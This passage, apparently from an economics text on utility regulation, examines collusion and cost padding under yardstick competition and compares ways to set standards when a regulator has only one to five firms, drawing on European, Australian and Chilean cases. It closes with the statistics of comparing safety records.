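Each firm does better at 8 whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay at 10 than if they both go to 8. If they meet at every price review, they can sustain a deal to stay at 10 by threatening to compete forever after anyone breaks it. A firm that breaks the deal gains 100 now and loses 100 in each later period, so the deal holds if managers value the next period at least half as much as this one. With reviews five years apart, a manager who discounts the future by 10 percent a year values the next period at 62 percent of the current one, which is enough to sustain the deal.

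That threshold of one half doesn't depend on the number of firms, provided they are equal in size. Collusion is still easier in practice with few firms, because fewer people have to agree and it is easier to see who broke the agreement.

Private information gives firms another motive to collude, because payments large enough to stop a firm from lying alone can make it very profitable for firms to lie together. In the earlier scheme for encouraging honest cost reports, a bonus of 67 and a penalty of 267 deterred a lie worth 200. But if two low-cost firms both report "high", each gains the 200 and also collects the bonus. When the firms were less alike, the bonus had to be 900, so each would earn 1,100 by lying together.

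In *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, Tangerås (2002) studies how a regulator should respond to collusion. In the model, firms must agree to collude before they learn their own costs, and they cannot communicate afterwards. Under these conditions, collusion harms society only if the firms can commit to side payments. This makes sense because a regulator can try to set its own payments so that at least one firm gains by breaking the agreement, but a side payment can compensate that firm for keeping it.

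When side payments are possible, the regulator has to make lying less profitable. In a 1999 version of the paper, Tangerås found that the regulator should give highly productive firms stronger incentives to cut costs, and less productive firms weaker ones, than would be best without collusion. The earlier fixed-price example shows why weaker incentives help. A firm that needed only 900 gained 200 if it could pass for one that needed 1,100. If firms that report high costs instead receive 550 plus half their actual costs, an honest high-cost firm still breaks even, but the liar gains only 100. However, firms with genuinely high costs then have less reason to reduce them.

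Tangerås also found that collusion remains costly when firms' private information is almost perfectly correlated. An earlier model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort implied that the cost would disappear. So choosing very similar comparators does not eliminate this problem, although it helps with nearly everything else.

### Collusion in the laboratory

Potters and colleagues tested two yardsticks on students at Tilburg University. Each student ran a monopoly, chose a unit cost c between 0 and 25, and played 50 rounds with the same partner without being able to talk. Pay depended on profit plus a benefit of slack, 40c − c², which was highest at a cost of 20, while the efficient cost was 4.

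Sixteen pairs played with a leave-one-out yardstick, so each firm's maximum price was the other's cost. Thirteen pairs played with a shared average. Without collusion, costs should have settled at 4 under the leave-one-out yardstick and 13.1 under the shared average, but average costs reached 18.4 by round 40 under the first and peaked at 16.8 under the second. Of the leave-one-out pairs, 56 percent colluded perfectly in more than half the rounds, compared with less than 20 percent of the shared-average pairs. The leave-one-out pairs achieved 76 percent of the greatest possible benefit to society and the shared-average pairs 88 percent, compared with the 73 percent that full collusion would have produced.

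The leave-one-out yardstick therefore did worse than the shared average, although it is better in theory. This is probably because players earned so little by competing under it, 144 points a round compared with 400 for colluding. Under the shared average, competing already earned them 353. Potters and colleagues also suggest that signals were clearer under the leave-one-out yardstick. Raising one's cost did not raise one's own price, so a partner could easily recognise it as an offer to cooperate.

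In *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition*, Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2017) studied a shared average weighted by firm size. Their experiment used groups of two and three students in Groningen, and their 2015 paper added groups with a leave-one-out yardstick. Players could chat before every round and played at least 20 rounds. Costs ranged from 1 to 20, and full collusion meant everyone chose 12. Without collusion, the price should have been 1 under the leave-one-out yardstick and between 4 and 6.67 under the shared average. The table gives average prices, followed by the share of rounds with full collusion.

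| Firms | Shared average | Leave-one-out average |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal | 10.32 (56%) | 10.73 (74%) |
| Two, sizes 2:1 | 10.76 (43%) | 9.80 (56%) |
| Three equal | 11.00 (72%) | 10.48 (63%) |
| Three, sizes 2:1:1 | 10.04 (58%) | 8.45 (26%) |
| Three, sizes 3:2:1 | 9.48 (34%) | 9.06 (44%) |

Overall, prices were slightly lower under the leave-one-out yardstick than under the shared average, 9.71 against 10.32, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Firms colluded fully in 53 percent of rounds under both yardsticks, but when full collusion failed, prices fell further under the leave-one-out yardstick. With two equal firms, prices were lower under the shared average, as in Tilburg, but here the difference could easily be due to chance. With three firms, or firms of different sizes, the leave-one-out average looks like the better choice.

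A best-practice yardstick, which set every firm's price at the lowest cost in the group, did worst. When Dijkstra and colleagues tested it with two firms of unequal size, the average price was 11.65 and the players colluded fully in 92 percent of rounds.

The evidence is less clear on whether larger groups collude less. Three equal firms colluded more than two under the shared average, and the 2017 paper reports that adding equal-sized firms may make collusion easier in theory too. Potters and colleagues suggest this may be because each firm has less influence on a shared average as the group grows, so competition becomes harsher and firms have more to gain by avoiding it. But Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2013) report in *Samenspanning bij maatstafconcurrentie* ("Collusion under yardstick competition"), a Dutch article on the experiment, that the difference between two and three players was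 not statistically significant. They add that other cartel experiments have found almost no collusion among more than three players.

Differences in size mattered more. Under the shared average, prices were about 1.2 lower in groups of three unequal firms than in groups of three equal ones. A Dutch proposal would have reorganised the country's energy networks into three to five companies of similar size. This would have made them easier to compare, but according to the 2013 article, it could also have raised prices by making collusion easier.

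These experiments probably exaggerate how much real utilities would collude. The Groningen players could make deals openly with no risk of a fine, and in both experiments players earned a large part of their pay directly from slack. Real managers also answer to owners who may want lower costs. The results still suggest that two or three firms may not compete even when the formula rewards it.

### Padding the accounts

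A firm can also manipulate its data on its own. Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2004), in *Strategic behaviour under regulatory benchmarking*, simulated this with the accounts of 28 electricity distributors in the northeastern United States. They scored the firms with DEA, using operating cost as the input and electricity delivered, customers and network length as outputs. Each firm had five years to reach its efficient cost, with the catch-up cut capped at 8 percent a year. The simulation also included a frontier shift of 1 percent.

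One utility had operating costs of $94.8 million and a score of 67.6 percent. The table shows what would have happened if it had inflated its costs in the year the regulator used for the comparison.

| Costs inflated by | Efficiency score | Extra allowance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | $1.6 million (0.4%) |
| 5% | 64.3% | $13.3 million (3.6%) |
| 10% | 61.4% | $31.9 million (8.7%) |

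The padding lowered the firm's efficiency score, so multiplying the score by the inflated cost still gives an efficient cost of about $64 million. But the firm's five-year path of cost reductions started from a higher level, and the 8 percent limit stopped the regulator from requiring steeper cuts. The utility would gain $31.9 million if it only moved costs on paper from another business, or about $22 million if it really spent the extra $9.5 million in that year.

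Four other utilities gained even more in proportion, with 10 percent padding raising their allowances by about 10 percent. Two were so inefficient that they already faced the maximum cut, and the other two were on the frontier and kept their perfect scores. A limit on yearly cuts protects firms from a mistaken score, as in the Netherlands, but it also lets firms that reach the limit pad their costs with almost no penalty.

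A frontier firm that pads its costs can also help its rivals. In the earlier three-firm example, with customers as the only cost driver, firm A set the standard by serving 100,000 customers for 100 million. If A reports 110 million, it is still the cheapest and scores 1. But B's score rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and C's from 0.70 to 0.77, which adds 15 million a year to what the regulator considers efficient for them. With few firms, one firm's accounts are more likely to determine everyone's target.

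A merger can have the same effect without any misreporting. When Jamasb and colleagues combined the utility from the table with one on the frontier, the merged firm scored 91.5 percent, even though the two firms' separate efficient costs added up to only 78 percent of their combined spending. The networks had not changed, but the benchmark had lost an efficient comparator. The merged firm's allowance rose by $58.5 million over five years. The scores of two other utilities also rose, from 57.6 to 67.3 percent and from 38.1 to 42.7 percent. Authorities reviewing mergers therefore also have to consider whether firms want to merge because of the benchmark.

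Firms can also argue for a benchmarking model that suits them. When Jamasb and colleagues fixed the weights on the three outputs, giving half the weight to customers, the score of one firm on the efficiency frontier fell to 87.4 percent and the firm lost 7.5 percent of its allowance. Firms with opposite interests may block one another's proposals, but this protection is weaker with only two or three firms.

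All eight electricity regulators that Jamasb and colleagues surveyed had seen firms try to influence the benchmarking method, as well as possible gaming of costs, such as shifting them between an electricity business and a gas business. Most of this behavior is legal, and it can be hard to distinguish from an honest disagreement about accounting. The timing of cost changes can provide a clue. Jamasb and colleagues cite a study of Chilean electricity distributors by Rafael Di Tella and Alexander Dyck, who found that costs fell in the first years after a price review and rose before the next one.

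Jamasb and colleagues recommend audits, comparing costs in review years with those in other years, and averaging the results of competing models. They also favour publishing the data so that outsiders can check it. A regulator could further reduce the reward for inflating costs by basing the starting allowance on several years of costs. If it averages five years, inflating one year's costs by 10 percent raises the starting allowance by only 2 percent.

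### When the regulator does not keep its word

A yardstick also depends on the threat that an inefficient firm will lose money, and a regulator may not want to carry out that threat. If the firm supplies a city's water, the regulator cannot let it stop operating, so its managers may expect the regulator to make up any loss.

A regulator's threat to let a firm fail is less believable when there are few firms. If one of two firms fails and the other takes it over, the regulator has nobody to compare the survivor with, whereas an industry of fifty would still have forty-nine comparators. The regulator can prepare by arranging for a temporary operator to keep the service running while the owners lose their investment. This protects customers and still gives owners a reason to avoid failure.

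The opposite temptation is to take away the gains of a firm that did well. Blackmon and Zeckhauser point out in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process* that once a utility has made an investment it cannot reverse, the regulator can refuse to pay for it. Suppose both firms in the example spend 100 to bring their unit costs down to 8. The regulator could then set the price at 8 and withhold the transfer. Both firms would keep supplying, since the price covers their running costs, but each would have lost 100. Firms that expect this will not invest, and their unit costs will stay at 10. Even a regulator that cares only about customers therefore gains by binding itself to repay investors.

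Comparison can make this temptation worse. *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel 1999) showed that a yardstick may discourage investment that would have made efficient operation possible, and that limiting what the regulator knows can be best. A regulator that cannot tell how far an investment has reduced costs has to leave the firm some profit, but a comparator's accounts may give it the information to take that profit away. The paper also found that a yardstick does not help if transfers cost society nothing and the regulator does not care who receives the money. Such a regulator could let each firm keep the full value of its savings.

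Margaret Meyer and John Vickers showed in 1997 that comparing firms can worsen or ease the related ratchet problem, in which a firm holds back because good results today bring a tougher target tomorrow. If a firm's costs fall by 10 percent, a regulator with no other firms to compare it with might put half of the fall down to luck and tighten the next target by 5 percent. If peers exposed to the same luck saw no fall, the regulator will credit the firm with the whole improvement and may tighten its target by 10 percent, which gives the firm more reason to hold back. But if the firms have similar underlying efficiency, the regulator can already tell from the peers' costs what is achievable, so the firm's own result affects its next target less.

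*Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (Faure-Grimaud and Reiche, 2003) makes a more optimistic argument. In its model, a regulator that can't commit to long-term contracts does just as well with short-term ones, provided that firms' private information is correlated, because it can use each firm's information to check the others. This no longer holds if there is a limit on how much a firm can be made to pay. Real utilities always have such a limit, because they can go bankrupt, so the result offers little reassurance in practice.

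*Price Regulation, Investment and the Commitment Problem* (Levine and Rickman, 2003) suggests delegating decisions to a regulator that will credibly leave firms some future profit. In their model, this increases investment and weakens the ratchet. Laws that fix the method in advance, or give firms a right of appeal, can serve a similar purpose, but they also make it harder to correct a wrong benchmark, as the German and English disputes showed.

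### Improvements that every firm can use

Even when everyone is honest and the regulator keeps its word, a yardstick affects which improvements firms pursue. As the earlier example of spillovers showed, it discourages improvements that other firms can copy. Kuosmanen and Johnson cite theoretical work by Dag Morten Dalen, who found that a yardstick discourages investment that helps the whole industry but encourages investment that helps only the firm making it.

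Suppose one of the two firms can spend 50 developing a better way to find leaks, which would reduce unit cost by 1. If the method works only on its own network, the firm saves 100, for a net gain of 50. If the other firm can use the method too, society saves 200, but the inventor's price also falls by 1, which cancels out its own saving and leaves it 50 worse off. It therefore won't develop the more valuable invention, or will try to keep it secret.

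Having few comparators makes this worse when knowledge spreads slowly. If one neighbour copies the method and cuts its costs by 1, the inventor's price falls by 1 in an industry of two firms but by only 0.1 in an industry of eleven. The regulator can pay for shared research separately, if the results are open to everyone, or let the inventor keep its old price for a few years.

### Warning signs and safeguards

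| Problem | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A firm influences its own benchmark | The firm's allowance changes when the regulator removes its data | Leave out the firm and any others with the same owner |
| Firms collude | Costs stay high and move together, with no shared cause such as energy prices | Add comparators from outside the group; avoid making firms equal in size just to ease comparison |
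| Firms inflate or move costs | Costs rise before each review, or move between businesses | Audit the accounts; average several years; limit the effect of the firm's own starting cost |
| A merger weakens the benchmark | Other firms' scores rise although their costs have not changed | Recalculate the scores before approving the merger |
| The regulator rescues a failing firm | Firms overspend and expect a later adjustment | Arrange a temporary operator; make owners bear losses first |
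| The regulator takes back gains | Firms put off investment or savings until after a review | Fix in advance how long firms keep savings and how they recover investment |
| Firms neglect shared improvements | Spending on joint research falls, or firms keep new methods secret | Fund shared research outside the yardstick |

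## Setting standards when there are only one to five firms

The Netherlands has one company that runs the high-voltage electricity grid, TenneT, and one that runs the national gas pipelines, Gasunie Transport Services. Neither has a domestic peer, so the regulator can't calculate a leave-one-out average. A regulator with five firms can, but by the earlier arithmetic it can't correct that average for three cost drivers without doubling the error. In either case, the regulator can look for comparators abroad, compare single tasks, have engineers design an imaginary efficient firm, judge each firm against its own past, offer it a choice of contracts, or send in experts. These methods are listed from most to least dependent on what other firms have achieved.

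### Comparators from abroad

Europe's energy regulators have pooled their operators' accounts several times. The TCB18 project, reported in *Pan-European cost-efficiency benchmark for electricity transmission system operators* (2019) by the Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER), compared 17 operators in 15 countries. The consultancy Sumicsid, whose team included Agrell and Bogetoft, left out land costs and taxes and adjusted for wages, inflation and the assumed life of equipment. It then applied DEA to total cost with three cost drivers. The main one, "NormGrid", is the sum of an operator's lines, cables and transformers, each weighted by the normal cost of such equipment and corrected for the land it stands on. The other two were transformer capacity and line length adjusted for winding routes and steel towers.

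The average score was 89.8 percent, which suggested that operators could save about 10 percent. But hardly any operator scored near that average. Eight scored 100, two scored 97 and 99, and the other seven scored between 67 and 83. Sumicsid had treated four of the eight as outliers and kept them from setting the standard. That left thirteen operators to set it, one more than the rule of thumb requires for one cost and three drivers.

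The study describes its results as robust, which is true of the averages but not of every operator's score. When Sumicsid raised the assumed interest rate from 3 to 4.5 percent, the average score fell by 4.5 percent, but one operator's score fell by 12 percentage points. Adjusting part of past investment for local wages changed the average by less than 1 percent and individual scores by between −9 and +3 points. A regulator setting one company's revenue needs that company's score to be stable. NormGrid also measures output by equipment instead of service, so an operator that builds a line nobody needs raises its measured output along with its costs.

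The Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), used TCB18 to set the efficiency of both national operators for 2022–2026. Gasunie Transport Services expected costs of €1,000 million in 2022 but was allowed to collect €929 million. ACM applied two efficiency incentives, the benchmark and a yearly productivity target, though other adjustments may explain part of the gap. TenneT hired Oxera, whose *Assessment of Sumicsid's TCB18 response* called the scores "not robust" and unusable for regulation in their current form. Sumicsid defended the gas half of the study in its *Response to the Oxera report on TCB18-GTS* (2021).

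The courts never settled that argument. In July 2023 the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal struck down ACM's decision for other reasons, according to ACM's amended decision, *Gewijzigd methodebesluit transporttaken TenneT 2022-2026* (2023). The tribunal accepted that a regulator may judge a national operator by an international comparison, but found that this one fell short of the legal standards of care, transparency and verifiability and violated TenneT's right to defend itself. Frontier Economics adds that, according to the ruling, the parties could not see the data and the study did not show where any inefficiency came from. The tribunal ordered ACM to set TenneT's efficiency at 100 percent, and ACM had to do the same for the gas operator.

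TenneT could not see the other operators' data because they had failed to agree on sharing it. In the successor project, TCB21, the regulators offered each company that gave up confidentiality the data of every other company that did the same. CEER (2024) lists only six operators that accepted. The electricity operators among them were TenneT and those of Cyprus, Lithuania and Estonia, so TenneT could check its score against data from only three other companies, all from much smaller countries, and only in aggregated form. Foreign companies gain little by helping a Dutch regulator, so the regulator has to secure the right to disclose their data before the benchmarking starts. If a firm cannot reproduce its own score from the data it may see, the comparison is unlikely to be upheld on appeal.

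Aoife Brophy Haney and Michael Pollitt described a similar gap between theory and practice in 2013, after surveying 25 national regulators. New statistical methods for separating inefficiency from unmeasured differences between firms looked promising, but regulators had barely begun to use them. Choosing cost drivers was also especially hard for transmission because there were so many possible ones.

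### Foreign data for a country with a few firms

Foreign data are more useful to a country that has several firms of its own. Australia had 13 electricity distributors when its energy regulator began to benchmark their operating costs. The regulator's consultants added 18 from New Zealand and 37 from Ontario, and gave each country its own cost level in the model. The model used data from all 68 firms to estimate how much an extra customer or kilometre of line adds to costs. But it compared each Australian firm's efficiency with that of other Australian firms, so a general difference in wages or accounting between Australia and Ontario did not affect the firm's score.

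The earlier formula shows how much this can help. Suppose again that unexplained costs vary by 10 percent and the model has three cost drivers. Each row of the table shows the error in a home firm's gap to its benchmark.

| Home firms | Home data only | With 55 foreign firms |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| 1 | No estimate | No estimate |

Adding foreign data almost halves the error when there are five home firms, provided that each cost driver has the same effect in every country. The method fails when there is only one home firm, because the model cannot separate the country's cost level from the firm's inefficiency. TCB18 had to assume that its adjustments had removed every difference between countries, so any difference they missed appeared as inefficiency or efficiency.

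In April 2015 the Australian regulator used the model to cut the operating allowances of distributors in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. The distributors appealed, and in 2016 the Australian Competition Tribunal set the cuts aside because the regulator had relied too heavily on a single model and had not adequately accounted for differences between the firms. The Federal Court upheld that part of the ruling in 2017. The regulator has kept the foreign data, but according to Frontier Economics it now combines several models and checks them against simple cost indicators.

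Pollitt concludes that regulators find it hard to justify a price cut using evidence from abroad, and that letting foreign companies buy domestic ones is a more reliable way to import good practice. These takeovers also leave the number of domestic comparators unchanged, unlike the water mergers described earlier.

### Comparing tasks instead of firms

Two companies that are hard to compare as a whole may still do many of the same things. Pollitt distinguishes comparisons of functions, such as an IT department or a head office, from comparisons of tasks, such as repairing a fault or installing a transformer. A regulator can compare a firm's functions with those of firms in any industry, which helps even if it regulates only one firm. Britain's electricity regulator compared tasks in the 1990s. Haney and Pollitt's survey of 43 electricity regulators, published in 2009, found that such activity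 comparisons had been more common than DEA.

The regulator defines a unit of work, for example replacing one kilometre of underground cable in a city street. It collects data on the cost per unit, multiplies a reasonable unit cost by the amount of work the firm needs to do, and adds up the costs of all the tasks. Because the amount of work is counted separately from the unit cost, a firm in a sparsely populated region does not look inefficient merely for having more cable.

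Adding up the lowest cost for each task can produce a target that no firm could meet. Suppose two firms each spend 100, one with 40 on repairs and 60 on replacing old equipment, the other with 60 on repairs and 40 on replacement. Taking the lower figure for each task gives an allowance of 80, but a firm that replaces less equipment has more faults to repair. If the combined target is well below every firm's total cost, the regulator has probably made this mistake. The regulator can avoid it by comparing firms on repairs and replacement together.

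Task comparisons also depend on how firms allocate their costs. A firm can make repairs look cheap by booking the repair crew's supervisors as head office staff, so it is a warning sign when the cost of compared tasks falls and other costs rise by a similar amount. Task comparisons also miss unnecessary work, since a firm may cheaply replace cable that didn't need replacing.

### An engineer's model of an efficient firm

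A regulator can have engineers design a comparator instead of looking for one. They start with the location and demand of the real firm's customers, work out the cheapest network that would serve them reliably at current equipment prices, and add the staff needed to run it. According to Pollitt, Brazil's regulator assessed 61 distributors this way around 2004. Frontier Economics considers such models better suited than statistical ones to small samples and to new activities with no past costs, but harder to follow and more expensive to build.

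An imaginary firm's network is designed with hindsight, whereas a real network grew over decades as towns expanded, and its owner cannot move it. Germany's model for its high-voltage operators therefore has a "greenfield" version, which designs the network from scratch, and a "brownfield" version, which takes account of what is already there. If a firm spends 100, and the greenfield version costs 80 and the brownfield version 95, then today's managers could have avoided only 5 of the apparent waste of 20.

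Chile has used model companies for distribution since the 1980s. As Jamasb and Pollitt describe, its National Energy Commission grouped comparable distributors and based each group's allowance on the costs of an efficient company designed for that group. Until a reform in 2019, the commission and the companies each commissioned a cost study, and the allowance was a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on the commission's study and one third on the companies'. If the commission's estimate was 80 and the companies' was 120, the allowance was 93.3. Every 3 that the companies' consultants added to their estimate raised the allowance by 1, so the companies had a reason to estimate too high, while the commission had a reason to estimate too low. A wide gap between two studies of the same model company shows that the result depends on who paid for the study.

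Sweden's regulator compared what distributors charged with the value of a computer-designed network for the same customers, beginning with their revenues for 2003. It ordered some companies that charged much more to repay customers. The companies went to court, arguing that the model was too complicated for them to predict its results and too sensitive to small changes in the data. The regulator settled the cases in 2008 and then abandoned the model. European law was also pushing Sweden to set its method in advance, whereas the model had judged revenues after companies had collected them, too late for them to respond to the incentive.

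Spain's use of model firms was less risky. Jamasb and Pollitt report that its regulator used them to divide part of total revenue among distributors. An error that affected every model equally would therefore not have changed customers' bills.

### The firm's own past

If there are no real or hypothetical comparators, the regulator can start from what the firm spent last year and require steady improvement, using data from other industries to set the pace. For TenneT, ACM used eight sectors of the Dutch economy, including construction, telecommunications and finance, and weighted each by its relevance to a transmission operator. Productivity and input prices in those sectors over 2001–2017, a period with two full business cycles, implied a frontier shift of 0.5 percent a year. This figure remained in force after the tribunal rejected the benchmark.

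ACM's method may also overstate how fast an already efficient firm can improve, because the sector figures include firms that were catching up with better ones. A larger problem is that a trend does not measure the level of costs. If a firm wastes 20 percent of its budget, and its costs and the efficient level both fall by 0.5 percent a year, it still wastes about 20 percent five years later. Pollitt warns that if the regulator also resets prices to restore normal profits, customers pay for that inefficiency for a long time.

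Profit-sharing gives a firm a reason to remove some of its slack, which reveals that the slack was there. Southern California Edison, an electricity company, began a five-year profit-sharing plan in 1996. The plan required the company's prices to fall by up to 1.6 percent a year in real terms, and it shared gains and losses according to how far the company's rate of return was from a target.

| Distance from the target return | Shareholders' share of each further dollar gained or lost |
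|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 points | 100% |
| 0.5 to 3 points | 25%, rising to 100% |
| 3 to 6 points | 100% |
| More than 6 points | The regulator reopens the plan |

Suppose the company has $1 billion of capital and its return is 2 percentage points above target, which gives it an extra $20 million. Shareholders keep the first $5 million. If their share of the rest rises evenly, they keep about $7 million of the next $15 million, and customers get the other $8 million. The rising share rewards the firm more for later savings, which are usually harder to find. But just beyond the first band, shareholders keep only 25 cents of the next dollar, so the firm may stop cutting costs there unless it expects to save much more.

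Such plans need no comparators. Jamasb and Pollitt trace the idea to mid-nineteenth-century England, and Pollitt cites Hawaii as a recent example. But firms can pad their accounts or let costs rise before a review. Padding is especially hard to detect without comparators, because large first-year savings could come from good management or an inflated starting point.

### Letting the firm choose its contract

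A firm usually knows roughly what it will have to spend, and a menu of contracts gives it a reason to reveal this. Allowed revenue is a fixed sum, a, plus a share, 1 − b, of the firm's actual costs, C, so the firm's profit is a − b × C. The regulator offers several combinations of a and b and lets the firm pick one. In this example, the regulator believes that costs will be between 90 and 110.

| Contract | Fixed sum | Share of costs repaid | Profit if costs are 90 | Profit if costs are 100 | Profit if costs are 110 |
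|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 20% | **10** | 2 | −6 |
| B | 53.5 | 50% | 8.5 | **3.5** | −1.5 |
| C | 22 | 80% | 4 | 2 | **0** |

A firm that expects costs of 90 does best with A, one that expects 100 with B, and one that expects 110 with C. The first firm would be 6 worse off with C than with A, because C would let it keep only a fifth of any saving. If the last firm chose A, it would have to bear most of its own overspending. The regulator can therefore infer a firm's expected cost from its choice, without asking for a forecast.

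A single fixed price would have to be 110 to cover every case. If the three cost levels are equally likely, customers pay an average of 104.5 under the menu, a saving of 5.5. But a firm that chooses C keeps only 20 pence of each pound it saves, so it has little reason to cut its costs. The low-cost firm also earns a profit of 10, because without it the firm would have no reason to reveal that its costs are low.

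Ofgem offered British electricity distributors a menu of this kind for capital spending in its 2005–10 review. Its consultants estimated what each company needed to spend, and the menu expressed all amounts relative to that estimate, set at 100. A company that forecast 100 received an allowance of 105, a bonus of 2.5 and 40 percent of any saving. A company that forecast 140 received an allowance of 115, paid a penalty of 2.4 and kept 20 percent of any saving. A company that expected to spend 100 would therefore earn 4.5 by forecasting honestly and 0.6 by forecasting 140.

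The regulator still needs an outside cost estimate to design the menu. Jamasb and Pollitt name this as the main obstacle, because the regulator has to know a good deal about the range of likely costs. If the true range in the example is 70 to 90, every firm picks A and the firm with the lowest costs earns 26. If very different firms choose the same option and then underspend heavily, the menu is probably too generous. The ratchet problem applies here too, since a firm may hide its true costs if it expects its choice to count against it at the next review.

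### Expert supervision

A regulator can also repay a firm's costs and have specialists examine its operations instead of relying on formulas. The Netherlands will do this from 2027 for both its two national operators and its regional distributors, replacing the average-cost yardstick now used for the distributors. ACM argues that a price cap suits an industry with fairly stable and predictable costs, whereas the energy transition requires large investments that nobody can forecast well. England plans a similar move for water.

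Oxera's *ACM's ontwerpmethodebesluiten voor de netbeheerders van de gas- en elektriciteitsnetten* (2025) describes draft rules under which a company recovers its costs and a reasonable return, minus any "evidently inefficient" costs. These come from plain waste, breaking the law, work outside the company's legal tasks, or practices that ACM has already told the company are inefficient. ACM examines processes such as purchasing, planning and risk management. It also tracks indicators such as connection times and cost per unit of work, comparing each company with its own average over the previous three years, with other companies, or both.

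If ACM finds a problem, it can reject the cost at once or ask for improvements. If it asks for improvements, the company has three months to propose a plan and, if ACM rejects it, another two months to submit a better one. After that, ACM can impose its own plan. It cuts the company's revenue only if there is no approved plan or the company fails to carry one out.

This is close to cost-plus regulation, where b is zero in the earlier formula. Oxera objects that an efficient company can earn no more than the normal return, while an inefficient one may earn less, so no company gains by doing especially well. Oxera has worked for the operators, who would benefit from a scheme with rewards, but its objection follows directly from the rules. The lack of reward matters most for routine costs, where a firm could find savings that no inspector would think of. For urgent grid expansion, a delay may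 cost the country more than some waste would, so the assurance of being repaid matters more.

Supervision requires far more information than a yardstick does. To judge a purchasing department, officials need tender documents, the alternatives it rejected and someone who knows what good purchasing looks like. Oxera warns of heavy reporting, unequal treatment as long as the standards are vague, and micromanagement that discourages companies from trying new methods. A careful review can also leave outsiders with little to check. For the COBRA cable to Denmark, ACM replaced the benchmark with an assessment by the engineering consultancy DNV GL, which examined the project's justification, tendering and cost control and found it 100 percent efficient. The score may be right, but outsiders have no comparable cable to check the price against.

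The other danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Inspectors who spend years with one company depend on it for information, may hope to work there, and can start to see its habits as normal. Comparison with other firms offers some protection because another firm's lower cost does not depend on the inspector's opinion. Without that comparison, a regulator can rotate its staff, bring in outside experts and publish its findings. A long run of reviews that never reject a significant cost would be concerning, although a well-run firm would produce the same record.

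In February 2026, ACM announced that network companies and organisations of energy producers, traders and business users had signed an agreement on the new method. The signatories gave up the right to challenge it in court, apart from one dispute over how distributors divide certain depreciation costs among themselves. After two decades of litigation, this lets the companies concentrate on the overloaded grid, but it also removes a way of finding errors. ACM lists no organisation of household customers among the signatories, although two had sat on the advisory group for the previous method. ACM plans to make up for some of this by examining investment plans more closely and involving network users earlier.

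### Choosing a method

The table starts with the cases that allow the most comparison. A regulator can combine methods, for example by using task comparisons for maintenance but supervision for a new undersea cable.

| Firms available | Main method | When to stop relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five, much alike | Leave-one-out average with at most one cost driver | Removing one firm changes the others' allowances a lot |
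| Two to five, different, with many similar firms abroad | Home average, with the effects of cost drivers estimated from foreign data | A driver has clearly different effects at home and abroad |
| Two to five, different, but doing similar tasks | Comparison of tasks, with related tasks grouped together | Costs move to activities outside the comparison |
| One, with counterparts abroad that share their data | Foreign comparison as an opening position in negotiations | The firm can't check its score, or the score depends on one assumption |
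| One to five, using well-understood technology | Engineering model that takes existing assets into account | Two competent teams reach very different results |
| One to five, with a cost range the regulator can estimate | Menu of contracts | Every firm picks the same contract and underspends |
| One to five, with stable costs but no outside estimate | Own past costs, an outside productivity trend and profit-sharing | Costs rise before each review |
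| One to five, with new or rapidly changing work | Expert supervision, with rewards for savings on routine costs | Reviews never reject a cost, or officials start making the firm's decisions |

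## Setting safety standards by comparison

A utility that spends too much harms its owners or customers, but one that spends too little on safety may harm mostly other people, such as a plant's neighbours, and this makes comparison less effective. Suppose an accident would cause 1,000 million of damage, of which the plant's owner would bear 200 million and its neighbours the rest. The table gives amounts in millions a year, and the last two columns add the expected damage to the spending.

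| Spending on precautions | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected cost to the owner | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | 2% | 9 | 25 |
| 12 | 1% | 14 | 22 |

The owner does best by spending nothing, although spending 12 million would be best for society. If five identical owners all spend nothing, and the regulator requires each to be at least as safe as the average of the other four, they all comply without spending anything. In Shleifer's model, using the other firms' average worked well because each firm kept whatever it saved by getting its costs below that average. A firm that is safer than required gets little of the benefit, so it has no similar reason to exceed the standard.

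The rule in this example is a relative standard, a requirement defined by what other firms do. The alternative is an absolute floor, a minimum that applies whatever other firms do, such as a 1 percent limit on the yearly chance of an accident. Cost yardsticks can also make safety worse. Tangerås, introducing a yardstick model that includes quality, explains that people with several tasks tend to neglect the less rewarded ones. Those may include safety that nobody measures.

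### How little an accident record proves

Serious accidents are rare, so a regulator comparing accident records has very little data. If each of n independent trials has the same probability p of an accident, the chance of having none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Five firms with 20 accident-free years each have 100 firm-years, so their average risk could still be as high as 3 percent a year. One firm's 20 years rule out only risks above about 14 percent a year (the 3/n estimate is slightly too high for so few trials). To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the five firms would need 30,000 accident-free firm-years, or 6,000 years each, and the early years would count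 only if the firms still worked in the same way.

Records with some accidents in them are not much more useful for telling firms apart. Suppose one firm has had two incidents and another has had five, with equal exposure, meaning that both did the same amount of the risky activity. If the firms are equally safe, each of the seven incidents was as likely to happen at one as at the other, like seven tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as two to five is

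2 × (1 + 7 + 21) ÷ 128 ≈ 0.45

This is the two-sided p-value, meaning that equally safe firms would differ at least this much almost half the time. With seven incidents, only a split of none to seven would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even if the second firm really were two and a half times as dangerous, the test would detect the difference less than 10 percent of the time. The regulator would need about 40 incidents for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

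When a regulator ranks more firms, the top firm may owe its place to luck, as it may in cost comparisons. If seven incidents fall at random on five equally safe firms, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one firm will have none. A regulator who made that firm the model for the others would usually be rewarding luck.

### Near misses, process measures and audits

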